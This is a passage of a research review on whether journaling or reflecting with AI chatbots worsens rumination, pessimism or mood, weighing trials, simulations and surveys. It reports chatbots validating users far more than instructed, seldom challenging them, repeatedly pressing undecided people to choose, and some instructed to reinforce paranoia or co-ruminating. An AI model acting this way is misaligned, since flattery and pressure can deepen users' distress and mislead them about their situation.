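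Users tended to write more paranoid messages after a more paranoid chatbot message (β = 0.374), and the chatbot's messages tended to become more paranoid after a more paranoid user message (β = 0.450). Both estimates accounted for how paranoid each side's earlier messages had been.

Two-way influence doesn't always lead to runaway growth. As a rough comparison, setting *b* to 0.374 and *c* to 0.450 in the small model gives *bc* = 0.17, so paranoia would grow only if *a* were above 0.83. The researchers also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and they chose the personas to imitate habits a chatbot might develop over a long relationship with a user. The results therefore don't show how an ordinary chatbot would reply to the lunch story.

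*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) reports longer tests on newer models. The researchers simulated patients with alcohol use disorder and tracked each one's hopelessness and other mental states. Patients could have up to four weekly sessions with a chatbot or read a self-help booklet in instalments. The chatbots were a GPT-5 version of ChatGPT, with and without instructions for a type of counselling; Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same instructions; and a popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI.

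The researchers found co-rumination in some conversations, where two parties keep going over problems and bad feelings without looking for a solution. One patient compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine. The Character.AI psychologist spent the exchange suggesting ways through the tunnels, and the patient answered each suggestion with a bleaker version of the metaphor. In another session, the patient's simulated thoughts included "This feels validating, but confirms my hopelessness."

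Severe psychological breakdowns were most common with Character.AI (13), followed by ChatGPT with the counselling instructions (12), ChatGPT without them (seven), the booklet (four) and Gemini (two). The differences between chatbots suggest that such loops depend a lot on the model and its instructions.

The booklet's other results are harder to believe. Its simulated readers had 489 adverse outcomes in total, including relapses and damaged relationships, compared with 217 for simulated patients who talked to ChatGPT without special instructions. These counts would make a standard health booklet more dangerous than any of the ordinary chatbots. It seems more likely that the simulated patients deteriorated because of how the researchers built them.

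### What simulated users cannot show

A simulated user produces text that resembles distress, but it has no life outside the conversation, so it can't show whether a real person would have felt better by morning. In the small model, tests with simulated users can help estimate *c*, because they show how a chatbot replies to distressed messages. They can't measure *a* or *b*, which depend on how people react.

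Some loops may also arise when two language models talk to each other. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), many conversations between two models became repetitive even though neither had any instructions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a discussion of school uniforms in which Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini ended up exchanging formulaic compliments.

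A model simulating a depressed user may also come to sound bleaker partly because its own earlier bleak messages are still in the transcript. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which a model expressed more frustration when it could see its earlier failed answers than when researchers hid them.

Steenstra and colleagues asked six professionals and three graduate students to rate how realistic their simulated patients were, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. One reviewer said that "two AI just got stuck in a loop with one another". They first cite this remark as a criticism of the simulation's realism, and later cite part of it as evidence of co-rumination. The loop could be either a flaw in the simulation or co-rumination, and only studies of real users can settle which.

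### From bad evenings to a bad future

The loop described so far explains how distress could last longer. It leads to pessimism only if the user also concludes that bad experiences will continue.

Rumination could begin with recall, because people in a low mood remember more negative events, and many people write mainly when something has gone wrong. Suppose a user writes 12 entries over 60 days, nearly all after bad days, and nine of them mention feeling ignored at work. The app accurately reports that feeling ignored "came up in nine of your twelve entries", but the user may take this to mean that they are ignored three-quarters of the time. If they were never ignored on the other 48 days, the true figure is nine days in 60, or 15%.

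The summary has now turned separate events into a pattern, which makes it easy to predict more of the same. When the user asks whether the next job will be any different, the model replies that they "may keep running into this", because its notes contain nine accounts of being ignored and nothing about the days when colleagues were friendly. The user could remain convinced of this long after the original distress has passed, especially if the app stores the summary and brings it up again.

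No study has tested this whole process. Memory experiments by Bensal and colleagues make it plausible that contrary evidence gets lost, and people who track their moods sometimes trust a tool's result over their own sense of how they feel. An app could interrupt the process by pointing out that its count covers entries rather than days, or by prompting the user to recall a time when colleagues did listen. It could also avoid using a diary about the current job to predict how the next one will go.

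### Lives not lived

Self-clones could feed regret more directly by showing users a life they didn't live, as some participants in *Mirror to Companion* feared. Under control theory, such a life might be hard to stop thinking about because the user can no longer attain it. For example, someone who turned down a job at 25 can still apply for a new one, but they can't go back and accept the original offer.

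A clone could also repeat the user's harshest opinions of themselves. An expert interviewed for *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* gave the example of someone who decides they are a narcissist after a partner criticizes them. A clone built from that description would speak as a narcissist and seem to confirm that belief. The paper therefore recommends copying traits selectively. Experts also warned that users may project their existing views of themselves onto the clone.

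*Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), which tested a working self-clone, found that people examined it closely and noticed small errors that others might have missed. Some found the clone believable and others did not, with few in between. Disbelief might protect people from a cruel clone, but it would also reduce the benefit of a kind one.

ISPR's *Multiverse platform wants you to watch AI clones live the life* (2026) discusses an EchoLabs platform on which users watch AI clones live the lives the users could have had. According to the article, the company would probably favour positive scenarios to keep people watching. For someone prone to regret, a happy version of the life they missed could be more painful than an unhappy one.

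### How the same system could break the loop

The features that might prolong rumination can also interrupt it. A person quoted in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) was grieving the life they had expected by now. Their "AI therapist" had questioned their pessimism about the future, telling them that this was "a pause rather than the end of the story".

In the DiaryMate study, some students compared the app's suggestions with their own thoughts and found a more positive way to see a past problem, or decided how to act if it happened again. One felt comforted because the suggested feelings made her experience seem less unusual. But other participants felt the AI's wording had displaced their own.

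Users also need to find the new interpretation believable. A participant in *Rewriting the Self* said an AI rewrite was "like seeing a very positive version of myself". Others found such rewrites intrusive, and one asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" Someone who feels like a failure may take a cheerful rewrite as proof that the app hasn't understood, and explain the failure again in more detail.

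A user can answer a concrete question without believing anything new. If a user says "I'm probably not cut out for this job", the app could ask which part of the report the manager criticised. If the user says it was the length of the summary, the app could ask what a shorter one would leave out. Once the user has decided to bring a one-page version on Monday, the app could suggest leaving the subject for the night.

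Suggesting that a user end their reflection also has risks. One student using DiaryMate wanted to go deeper into a subject, but the app kept offering sentences that wrapped up the day. Such suggestions could cut off reflection that a user needs, such as when they have started writing about a loss they usually avoid.

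## Does reflecting with an AI leave people worse off than writing alone?

To test this, researchers need to randomly assign people to discuss questions with an AI or answer the same questions alone in writing, and few trials have done so. In the most thorough one, people who reflected on their careers with an AI agent ended up slightly less settled and had slightly lower wellbeing than people who wrote alone. In shorter trials about upsetting experiences, people tended to feel better after talking to a chatbot than after writing.

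### Four days of career reflection

Soh and colleagues ran their trial twice in 2025, first with 165 students in one US metropolitan area and then with a national sample of 277 young adults, averaging about 25 years old. They recruited the national sample through a website that pays research participants, and 224 of the 277 finished. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, which all four of the trial's researchers worked on, reports the design and results.

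Participants filled in a short survey each day for four days, then did one reflection activity a day for four more. In the first activity, they chose a career goal that suited their interests, values and skills. In the second, they picked an obstacle and a strategy to deal with it, and in the third they turned that strategy into three steps with timelines. In the last, they imagined their future self and thought about who could support them. They also completed longer questionnaires before the programme, straight after it and a month later.

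One group did the activities in conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while the other typed answers to nearly identical questions in an online form. In the national sample, both formats asked people to summarise their own main themes at the end of an activity. People in both groups wrote about 1,400 words each over the four days, so the amount they wrote can't explain why the groups ended up different.

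The table shows how the AI group in the national sample compared with the group that used the form.

| Outcome | β for the AI group |
|---|---|
| Exploring current commitments in depth | −0.08 |
| Identifying with commitments already made | −0.07 |
| Committing to a career | −0.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −0.05 |
| Career doubt | 0.04 |
| Eudaimonic wellbeing (a sense that life has purpose and meaning) | −0.08 |
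| Career flexibility | 0.06 |
| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | 0.13 |

The daily surveys suggested that the programme helped people whether they reflected with the AI agent or wrote alone. It also improved mood in both groups, but positive mood rose less in the AI group. On this evidence, reflecting with the agent was less helpful than writing alone, but it did not make people feel worse than before they started.

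The differences are small. For two groups of similar size, *d* is usually about twice β, so the gap in eudaimonic wellbeing corresponds to a *d* of about 0.16. Roughly 56% of the people who used the form would score above the AI group's average. The two identity questionnaires have 11 scales in total, so one or two of these gaps could be due to chance. The student trial found no significant differences, although it was smaller and its agent had different instructions.

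### Doubt and distress

Someone who starts the programme sure about accounting and ends it wondering about teaching would score lower on commitment and higher on flexibility, which might be a good result for a 25-year-old. Soh and colleagues did not say whether the gains in flexibility and exploration were good or bad. However, they designed the programme to help people explore careers and commit to one, and the form did better on commitment.

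The wellbeing result is more worrying, because it's hard to see how a weaker sense of purpose helps anyone. But it might also be temporary, if people feel less purposeful while their plans are unsettled.

The trial also included a questionnaire on ruminative exploration, which is close to rumination and means worrying about which direction to take in life without getting any closer to choosing one. The reported differences between the groups do not include one on this scale. If a four-day conversation with an AI system tends to turn reflection into rumination, it would have been reasonable to expect a difference here.

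The participants also came from the general population, so the results provide little evidence about people who are currently depressed. Most of the activities asked concrete questions that led towards a plan, which Watkins's research suggests is the kind of self-examination least likely to encourage rumination. Someone prone to brooding who writes to a chatbot after every bad day, without working towards a plan, could respond quite differently. The results on commitment may not apply to that person at all, since a diary entry often involves no decision.

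### What the agent did

The trial's main results can't show why the two groups differed. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* therefore analysed all 17,930 conversation turns from the 185 people across both samples who talked to the agent. Two human coders labelled a sample of 100 agent turns and 100 participant turns. The researchers checked language models' labels against the humans', then used the models to label the rest.

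In the national trial, the agent validated participants in 51.7% of its turns, although its system prompt included an instruction not to be "overly agreeable". In the sample that humans checked, about 40% of this validation was only a brief opener such as "Great", so the agent gave more substantial validation in about a third of its turns.

The prompt also instructed the agent to ask gently challenging questions, but the agent raised a doubt or counterpoint of its own in only 1.2% of its turns, and more than half of the participants never received one. The instruction seems to have made no difference, since the agent in the student trial challenged people in 1.1% of its turns without being told to. The human coders agreed less about challenges than about anything else, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it was clearly very low. The team recommends replacing such instructions with rules that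 developers can check by counting, such as a limit of one praising phrase per reply.

The agent validated messages about half the time, whether people were exploring options, describing a hard day or typing only a few words. Its most common reply restated what the person had said, validated it and asked an open question. In theory, this sequence could keep a low mood going.

The team found no sign that reflecting with an AI left people worse off than writing alone in this trial. They compared eight features of each day's conversation with six evening self-reports, including rumination and negative mood, and none of the 48 links was reliable. The agent praised some people in 24% of its turns and others in 73%, but those who received more praise did not end the trial more doubtful, more ruminative or less committed, after the team adjusted for their starting levels. The daily tests could have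 missed links weaker than about β = 0.10, and because everyone received some praise, the study can't show the effect of receiving none.

These results are more reassuring about praise for plans, such as "That's a solid plan", than about validation in a diary. An AI replying to a diary entry may endorse the user's harsh judgement of themselves. The team could not measure whether the agent agreed with bad ideas, because nobody can objectively score a stranger's choice of career.

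The AI group was also less committed than the form group in the questionnaires afterwards, but this didn't show in what they wrote during the sessions. On a five-point scale of how firmly people worded their plans, they averaged 4.11 in their first message of a session and 4.32 in their last. Their reflections at the end of each activity contained about as many hedging words as the form group's. A developer who had only the transcripts would probably have concluded that the agent was helping people make up their minds.

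### Being asked to decide

Decision demands by the agent did predict a worse outcome. These are turns in which the AI asks the user to settle on one option, such as "Which of these paths fits you best?" The form asked for each decision once and accepted whatever the person typed. In the national trial, the agent made about ten decision demands per person over the four days, and 45% of them included praise.

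People did not choose in 15.3% of their 1,145 answers to these demands. Some wanted to combine the options, while others said they didn't know. The agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but people worded it less firmly than their other commitments (3.82 out of 5, compared with about 4.3). One exchange in nine ended with the person describing obstacles or frustration. One participant complained that the agent "sometimes would just rephrase their questions rather than asking new things".

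People who received more decision demands reported more career doubt at the end of the programme (β = 0.25, 95% CI 0.14 to 0.36). This analysis included 107 people and adjusted for age, gender and initial doubt. The link remained after further adjustment for how long people talked and how many messages they wrote. It was the only one of 32 links with end-of-programme outcomes that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

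This is still a correlation, because the agent repeated its question to people who were undecided. Suppose one participant already knows she wants to be a nurse, and another is torn between accounting and art. The agent asks the first to choose once and the second three times. If the second finishes with more doubts, the repeated questions may have unsettled him, or his initial indecision may have caused both the extra questions and the doubt. Controlling for initial doubt solves this only if the first questionnaire accurately measured how undecided participants were.

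Such a link can be misleading. For example, people who received more praise also reported more career doubt, but they had been more doubtful before they spoke to the agent. The link between praise and doubt disappeared once the team accounted for this, so it is not evidence that flattery harmed them.

Repeated demands predicted doubt less strongly (β = 0.12) than all demands did, and the link was not statistically significant. This fits poorly with the idea that pressure caused the doubt, because if being asked again unsettles people, repeated demands should predict doubt especially well. However, the national trial had only 175 repeated demands, so the estimate is imprecise. The link between all demands and doubt also fell to β = 0.13 when the team left out the planning day, which had the most demands. In the student trial, that link was 0.10 and could easily have been chance.

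Decision demands also can't explain most of the difference between the AI and the form. People who received more of them tended to make slightly more commitments, so the demands don't explain the AI group's lower commitment. The 32 tests did not cover eudaimonic wellbeing. The team suspects that the remaining differences came from something common to every AI conversation, such as the feeling of answering to someone. Soh and colleagues had suggested that people who write alone feel freer and more in control of their reflections. Their suggestion draws on self-determination theory, which predicts that people hold a choice more firmly when they reach it without outside pressure.

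An experiment could test the pressure explanation by randomly assigning people to either an agent that asks for each decision once or one that asks again. The team recommends that agents ask once, accept "I'm not sure" as an answer, and avoid praising an option while asking the person to choose. Until someone runs the experiment, following this advice seems sensible and has little downside.

The same advice could matter for a diary app that tries to move users from brooding to action. A question about what to do on Monday may help someone whose manager has criticised their report, but if the app asks it three times at ten at night, a person who has no answer could feel that they have failed at this too. In the trial, people who received more decision demands also reported somewhat more ruminative exploration at the end (β = 0.14), although this link was not statistically significant after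 the correction.

### A career coach called Leon

Feeling answerable to an AI system may also help people. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults in the UK and US to one of three groups and asked them to set three goals for the coming month. One group typed their goals with no help. Another first answered five written prompts about topics such as their career so far, priorities and the work that energised them. The third covered similar topics in a chat of about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

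Two weeks later, people who had talked to Leon reported more progress than those who had received no help (*d* = 0.33), but not significantly more than those who had answered the written prompts (*d* = 0.08). With about 110 people in each group, the second figure has a margin of error of about ±0.27, so either format could still have a modest advantage.

Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Schimpf and colleagues analysed only 323 of the 517 people. The app made people spend at least 20 minutes on the written questionnaire, and 53 abandoned it during the first session. Those who persisted may have been unusually patient or motivated, which could have made the questionnaire look more effective than it was.

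Leon's users felt more accountable for their goals than the questionnaire group (*d* = 0.43) and set much more specific goals. People who felt more accountable also tended to make more progress. The researchers estimate that greater accountability raised the progress of Leon's users by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, relative to the questionnaire group. As with decision demands, the researchers didn't randomly assign accountability, so some of its link with progress may reflect other differences between people who feel more and less accountable.

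Leon's users were not significantly less committed to their goals than the other groups, either on the day or two weeks later. This counts against the idea that talking to an AI system weakens commitment in general. The two trials' results may differ because Leon's users had one conversation that ended with goals they had chosen, while Soh and colleagues' participants spent four days examining theirs.

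Another possibility is that a system that seems to be waiting for an answer helps people who have already chosen a goal and unsettles those who haven't. A diary user who has decided to ask for a meeting might welcome being asked how it went. A user who keeps putting it off might feel guilty, as some people with depression did when they stopped filling in their mood trackers.

The Leon trial did not measure distress, so it mainly shows how much of a chatbot's benefit can come from the questions themselves. Without the questionnaire group, its results would have looked like clear support for talking to an AI.

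### Trials about upsetting experiences

In *AI as your ally*, Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked people to recall experiences similar to the manager's criticism in front of colleagues. According to *When No One's Around to Listen*, a university article from SMU about the study, 150 undergraduates described a frustrating experience with another person. They did this in two sessions a week apart, one in which they told Snapchat's My AI chatbot about it for ten minutes and one in which they typed their reflections into a Word document.

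Participants felt less anger, fear and frustration after talking to the chatbot than after writing. Sadness and stress did not differ significantly, and the chatbot did not make people feel less lonely or better supported. The sadness result matters here because rumination is more closely tied to low mood than to a burst of anger.

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared a chatbot with journaling on 12 topics. The researchers ranked the topics by how happy people felt when they journaled about them, from gratitude at the top to hurt feelings at the bottom. The chatbot's advantage in happiness grew by an average of 1.44 points with each step down the ranking. The chatbot's replies seem to have counteracted people's moods more than they followed them, because the advantage should have shrunk on more painful topics if gloomy entries usually drew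 gloomy replies that made people feel worse.

People who feel better right after a session may not be better off later. In Smyth's meta-analysis, the distress people felt straight after expressive writing was unrelated to their later health. A chatbot that comforts people could therefore make them feel better than writing would on the day, but leave them no better off, or worse off, than writing would a month later. Someone who feels soothed might also stop before working out what to do about the problem.

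In a longer trial, researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot that listened, validated their feelings and checked in on them. Others texted a fellow student they didn't know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Li's thesis on the same trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), treats the journal entry as the control condition.

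Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than after writing in the journal, but the chatbot did not reduce loneliness more than the journal did. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 2% with either one, and by about 9% among students who texted each other. The researchers say the trial does not show that chatbots harm people or make them lonelier.

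Writing a single sentence a day is a weak substitute for journaling. It gives people little opportunity to understand a problem or dwell on it, so the trial can't show how Sam compares with 20 minutes of writing. Sam was also meant to be a friend, and the main outcome was loneliness, which writing by oneself has no obvious way to relieve.

Other recent trials about feelings had no group that wrote alone. Menzel and Schimpf (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, compared a chatbot session with a survey. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compared two ways for AI to help with gratitude writing.

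After the UBC trial ended, students who had used Sam were more likely to continue than those who had written in the journal, but less likely than those who had texted another student. If people use a chatbot for longer than they would keep a journal, even a small effect per session, good or bad, could build up over more sessions.

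## What happens to mood and distress over weeks and months of use?

Randomised trials lasting six to eight weeks have not found that journaling apps or wellbeing chatbots worsen the average user's mood. People who choose to use chatbots a lot tend to be lonelier or more depressed, but it is unclear how much of this the chatbots cause. Very few studies have measured rumination, and hardly any have lasted longer than two months.

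### Eight weeks with a journaling app

The most relevant trial tested Mirror, a journaling app from the Child Mind Institute, a US charity that works on young people's mental health. *Digital Journaling Enables Privacy-Preserving Behavioral Phenotyping and Real-time Risk Monitoring at Scale* (Milham, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 507 young adults with mild to moderate symptoms of anxiety and depression. According to the Child Mind Institute's registry entry for the trial, *Mirror Journaling App Study*, participants were aged 18 to 25, lived in the US and came from a website that pays research participants.

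The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups for eight weeks. One group kept a guided journal, with structured prompts and regular feedback, and another wrote freely. Both groups also tracked their mood in the app. A third group only tracked their mood, and the control group received information about mental health resources.

Unlike a chatbot, Mirror's AI responds once to an entry and does not hold a conversation, according to the Child Mind Institute's *How We Built Responsible AI in Mirror Journal*. It can summarise the entry, offer a reflection on it or "remix" it by rewriting it in a different voice or format. The institute's *How Mirror Uses AI to Help Teens Understand Emotions* says that the AI also looks for patterns the writer may have missed. It checks each entry for signs of self-harm as well. When it classes an entry as high risk, the app withholds the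 summary and shows links to support, according to the institute's *Keeping Teens Safe in the Mirror Journaling App*.

The trial's published summary mentions only the AI's analysis of what people wrote, so it is unclear whether participants also received summaries or remixes. Either way, the trial can't show what happens when an AI system keeps asking follow-up questions.

After eight weeks, and again a month later, people who journaled were slightly less anxious than the control group (*d* = 0.16 to 0.19). These differences were no longer statistically significant after Milham and colleagues corrected for making several comparisons, which requires stronger evidence for each difference because a study of many outcomes will usually find a few by chance. They also used a Bayesian analysis to estimate the probability, given the data, that journaling reduced anxiety, and got 90% to 97%. They describe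 the benefit as specific to anxiety, so there is little reason to think the app relieved depression.

The trial is more useful as evidence against a large average harm. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for *d* between any two is about ±0.25. Even at the unfavourable end of that margin, people who journaled would be only about 0.1 standard deviations more anxious than the control group. However, participants knew which group they were in, and those with the app may have expected to feel better. The Child Mind Institute was also testing its own product.

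The reported result compares journaling only with the control group. Comparing all four groups could also have shown whether prompts and feedback work better or worse than writing freely, which is the comparison most relevant to rumination.

### When high-risk entries appear

Milham and colleagues also used AI to find entries that suggested the writer intended or was preparing to harm themselves or someone else. These high-risk entries came in clusters and tended to follow a sustained period of unpleasant, low-energy moods. They were most likely late at night and overnight. The odds of a high-risk entry fell by 23% with each extra year of age, which would make the odds for a 25-year-old about a sixth of those for an 18-year-old. The researchers found the main patterns again in a separate group of 16,630 people from the general population.

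Strong mood swings did not predict high-risk entries, but they did go with sudden drops in mood or energy. These results suggest that a week of steady low ratings is more worrying than a week of sharp ups and downs, though someone looking at a mood chart might assume the opposite.

This fits the idea that a low mood becomes more dangerous when it doesn't lift, as response styles theory also predicts. But it doesn't show that writing in the app contributed to the danger. Someone awake at two in the morning may open the app because they are already having a terrible night. Researchers could learn more by randomly varying the time of day when an app prompts people to write. If late-night writing itself makes people feel worse, a diary habit that begins at ten in the evening may be badly timed for some users.

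### A wellbeing chatbot for students

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a conversational app called Flourish. The study randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to use the app for six weeks or go on a waiting list. Users told the app how they felt and discussed it with a chatbot called Sunnie, which then suggested an activity, such as journaling, taking a walk or complimenting someone. The app also wrote a weekly report on their mood trends. Students typically used it for 5 to 20 minutes a week.

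After six weeks of discussing their moods with an AI system and reading its reports on them, students who used the app reported more positive feelings than the waiting-list group (*d* = 0.33). They also improved slightly more on loneliness, belonging and resilience. On average, the app did not detectably increase or reduce negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

Some of the app's advantage arose because students on the waiting list became less mindful over the term, while the app's users stayed about the same. Without a comparison group, researchers would have missed this benefit, and they could also mistake an ordinary end-of-term slump for harm.

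A waiting list is a weak comparison, though, because students may feel better just from being given something that is supposed to help. Cachia and colleagues measured about a dozen outcomes, and the six that favoured the app only just reached significance (*p* between 0.02 and 0.05), so one or two could be due to chance. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares.

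The results may also depend on how Sunnie responds to users in a bad mood. Its designers wanted it to move them from talking about their feelings to doing something, preferably with other people. A chatbot that kept asking about their feelings might have a different effect over six weeks.

### Four weeks of chatbot conversations

In a larger trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using a version of ChatGPT for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Some people typed, while others spoke to a chatbot with a neutral or a more engaging voice. The researchers asked some to discuss personal topics and others impersonal ones, and let the rest talk about anything. On average, people used the chatbot for about five minutes a day.

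The four main outcomes were loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. Depression, rumination and pessimism were not among them.

Fang and colleagues first reported that personal conversations with a chatbot slightly increased loneliness. They later revised their analysis, and the new version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of either the topic or the way people communicated. This is somewhat reassuring about self-disclosure, because if talking about oneself to a chatbot for a few minutes a day commonly made people lonelier, those assigned personal topics should have ended up lonelier than those assigned impersonal ones. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

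People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever group they were in. Fang and colleagues also found worse outcomes among people who trusted the chatbot more or felt more socially drawn to it. The researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so the trial does not show that heavy use harms people, although news reports often present it as evidence of this.

Suppose one participant has an ordinary month and chats for five minutes a day. Another goes through a breakup in the second week and starts talking to the chatbot for half an hour every night. If the second person is lonelier at the end, the breakup may explain both the loneliness and the extra use. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't rule this out, because the breakup came later.

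*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) was smaller, but it asked people to use chatbots in a way closer to self-reflection. It had 89 people talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. They could discuss topics such as struggles in their lives, stress at work or physical symptoms. Another 60 people used AI as they normally did. More than half of the 89 said they had a mental health condition.

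Attachment to the AI rose by about 33 percentage points in the active group. The weekly surveys mainly measured participants' attitudes to AI and their dependence on it, so they can't show whether the conversations also changed their mood. About a quarter of the participants dropped out, and those who found the conversations upsetting may have been more likely to leave.

### A programme designed to reduce rumination

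AI conversations might also reduce rumination if they teach people how to interrupt it. In *Large Language Model–Based Intervention for Emotion Regulation and Rumination Among University Students* (Fakouri, Khodabakhshi-Koolaee and colleagues, 2026), 15 students in Iran had eight weekly sessions with ChatGPT, while another 15 received no help. In the ChatGPT group, average rumination scores fell from 50.7 to 35.8 on a scale from 22 to 88. The researchers report that the improvement lasted at least three months.

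Each session had a topic, such as recognising automatic negative thoughts or solving problems, and came with sample prompts for the student to give ChatGPT. In one, the student described a negative thought and asked for help challenging it. In another, they asked for help planning how to prevent rumination. The eighth and last session reviewed these skills. Researchers also monitored the students' wellbeing, and a therapist was available if anyone became very distressed. The study is therefore evidence for a structured, supervised course, not for open-ended journaling alone with a chatbot.

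The evidence is weak even for a course like this. The researchers screened 144 students, but 114 did not take part, including 51 who declined. Fakouri and colleagues acknowledge that those who remained were probably more motivated and more favourable to AI. The paper describes the assignment to groups as "quasi-randomized" in one place and random in another. It also reports only a total score from the 22-item rumination questionnaire, and that total includes items that overlap with depression. Some of the fall in the score may therefore reflect better mood, and the results don't show whether brooding changed.

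The improvements were also suspiciously uniform. The reported test statistic (*t* = 17.39 for 15 students) implies that they had a standard deviation of only about 3.3 points around the average of 14.9. Given the questionnaire's reported reliability, measurement error alone should have produced a spread of about 5 points. This could be luck or a mistake in the reported figures. Either way, a larger trial needs to confirm the size of the effect.

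### Improvement without a comparison group

MindScape, the app that writes journal prompts from phone data, produced some of the earliest encouraging results for AI journaling. In a study published in 2024, 20 college students used it for eight weeks. Their positive feelings rose by 7%, their negative feelings fell by 11%, and a combined score for anxiety and depression fell from week to week. Their self-reflection scores rose by 6%. These results suggest that prompting the students to reflect more did not usually lead to over-introspection, which should have raised their distress.

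But the study had no comparison group without the app, so the students might have improved anyway. Taking part in a study may also have encouraged them to look after themselves. Twenty people are too few to rule out uncommon harms. If an app seriously harmed one user in 20, a study of this size would have about a 36% chance of including nobody it harmed.

In *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models*, Fan and Liu studied 16 adults in China with mild to moderate distress. Participants talked to Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, twice a week for four weeks. Their average score on a questionnaire about finding meaning in difficult experiences rose from 23.8 to 28.4 (*d* = 0.76). Many began with self-critical remarks and later described their problems in a more balanced way. The proportion of positive emotion words in participants' messages rose from 2.3% to 3.5%.

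The overlap between participants' vocabulary and Ernie Bot's also rose, from 14.8% in the first week to 31.6% in the fourth. They may therefore have borrowed some of their positive words from the chatbot, as some DiaryMate users adopted its emotional wording. A person might repeat a phrase like "manageable steps" because it has changed how they see a problem, or only because they have read it so often. Participants' diaries suggest that at least some of the change was real. One person with career worries started exploring new options between sessions, which looks more like reflection than rumination.

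Fan and Liu had no comparison group either, and people who join a study when distressed often feel better a few weeks later without any help. Fan and Liu also excluded anyone with severe depression or suicidal thoughts.

### Loneliness over a year

Longer studies have mostly observed how people use chatbots by choice. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They surveyed participants repeatedly to see whether changes in chatbot use came before changes in loneliness, or the other way round.

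Whether chatbot use predicted loneliness depended on the measure. Increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected later.

Lonely people might turn to chatbots for company, and the chatbots might then leave them feeling more isolated. But the evidence that chatbots increase loneliness rests on a single question, and Folk and Dunn warn against strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory. Seeking company from a chatbot is different from examining one's feelings with it, although a lonely person could easily do both in the same conversation.

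HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes how researchers at Aalto University in Finland compared Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika with posts by similar people over time. The Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts.

The researchers used statistical techniques to separate the app's effect from other influences. This makes the study stronger than a simple comparison, but the techniques can only adjust for influences that appear in the data. In interviews, 18 users of AI companions often described turning to one during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. If someone never mentioned their breakup on Reddit, the analysis could count the sadness that followed as an effect of Replika.

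### Depression in a national survey

The largest study, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), compared AI users with everyone else at a single point in time. It surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025, about 10% of whom used AI at least once a day. Participants also completed the PHQ-9 questionnaire, which scores depressive symptoms over the past two weeks from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms.

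People who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than those who never used it, after the researchers accounted for differences such as age, gender, education and income. Those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If AI use steadily made people more depressed, we would expect the heaviest users to score highest. They didn't, but the two estimates are close enough that the difference could easily be chance.

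Perlis and colleagues also asked what people used AI for. Personal use was linked to higher depression scores (by 0.31 points), while use for work or school was not. "Personal use" also covers recipes, travel plans and medical questions, and the researchers did not ask whether people used AI to examine their feelings. The finding is still sometimes taken as evidence about emotional conversations with AI.

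Daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression than people who used AI less often. The raw difference was six percentage points, with 32% of daily users affected compared with 26% of everyone else. Accounting for social media use did not change the main results, so AI use was not just a sign of spending more time online.

### Do distressed people use chatbots more?

People may use AI more because they are depressed, rather than becoming depressed because they use it (reverse causation). They may want someone to talk to at night, or find it easier to tell a chatbot about a problem than to tell a friend.

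A small amount of reverse causation could produce the survey's link between AI use and depression. Among people with at least moderate depression, about 12.5% used AI daily, compared with about 9.6% of everyone else. If the extra three people in every hundred started using AI because they felt low, the result would be much the same even if AI had harmed none of them. Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally consistent with AI use causing depressive symptoms, depressive symptoms causing AI use, or neither.

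A longitudinal study of Chinese adolescents, described in the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026), supports reverse causation more directly. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence on AI did not predict worsening mental health. One study can't establish the direction of causation for diary users, who may be older and use AI for different reasons.

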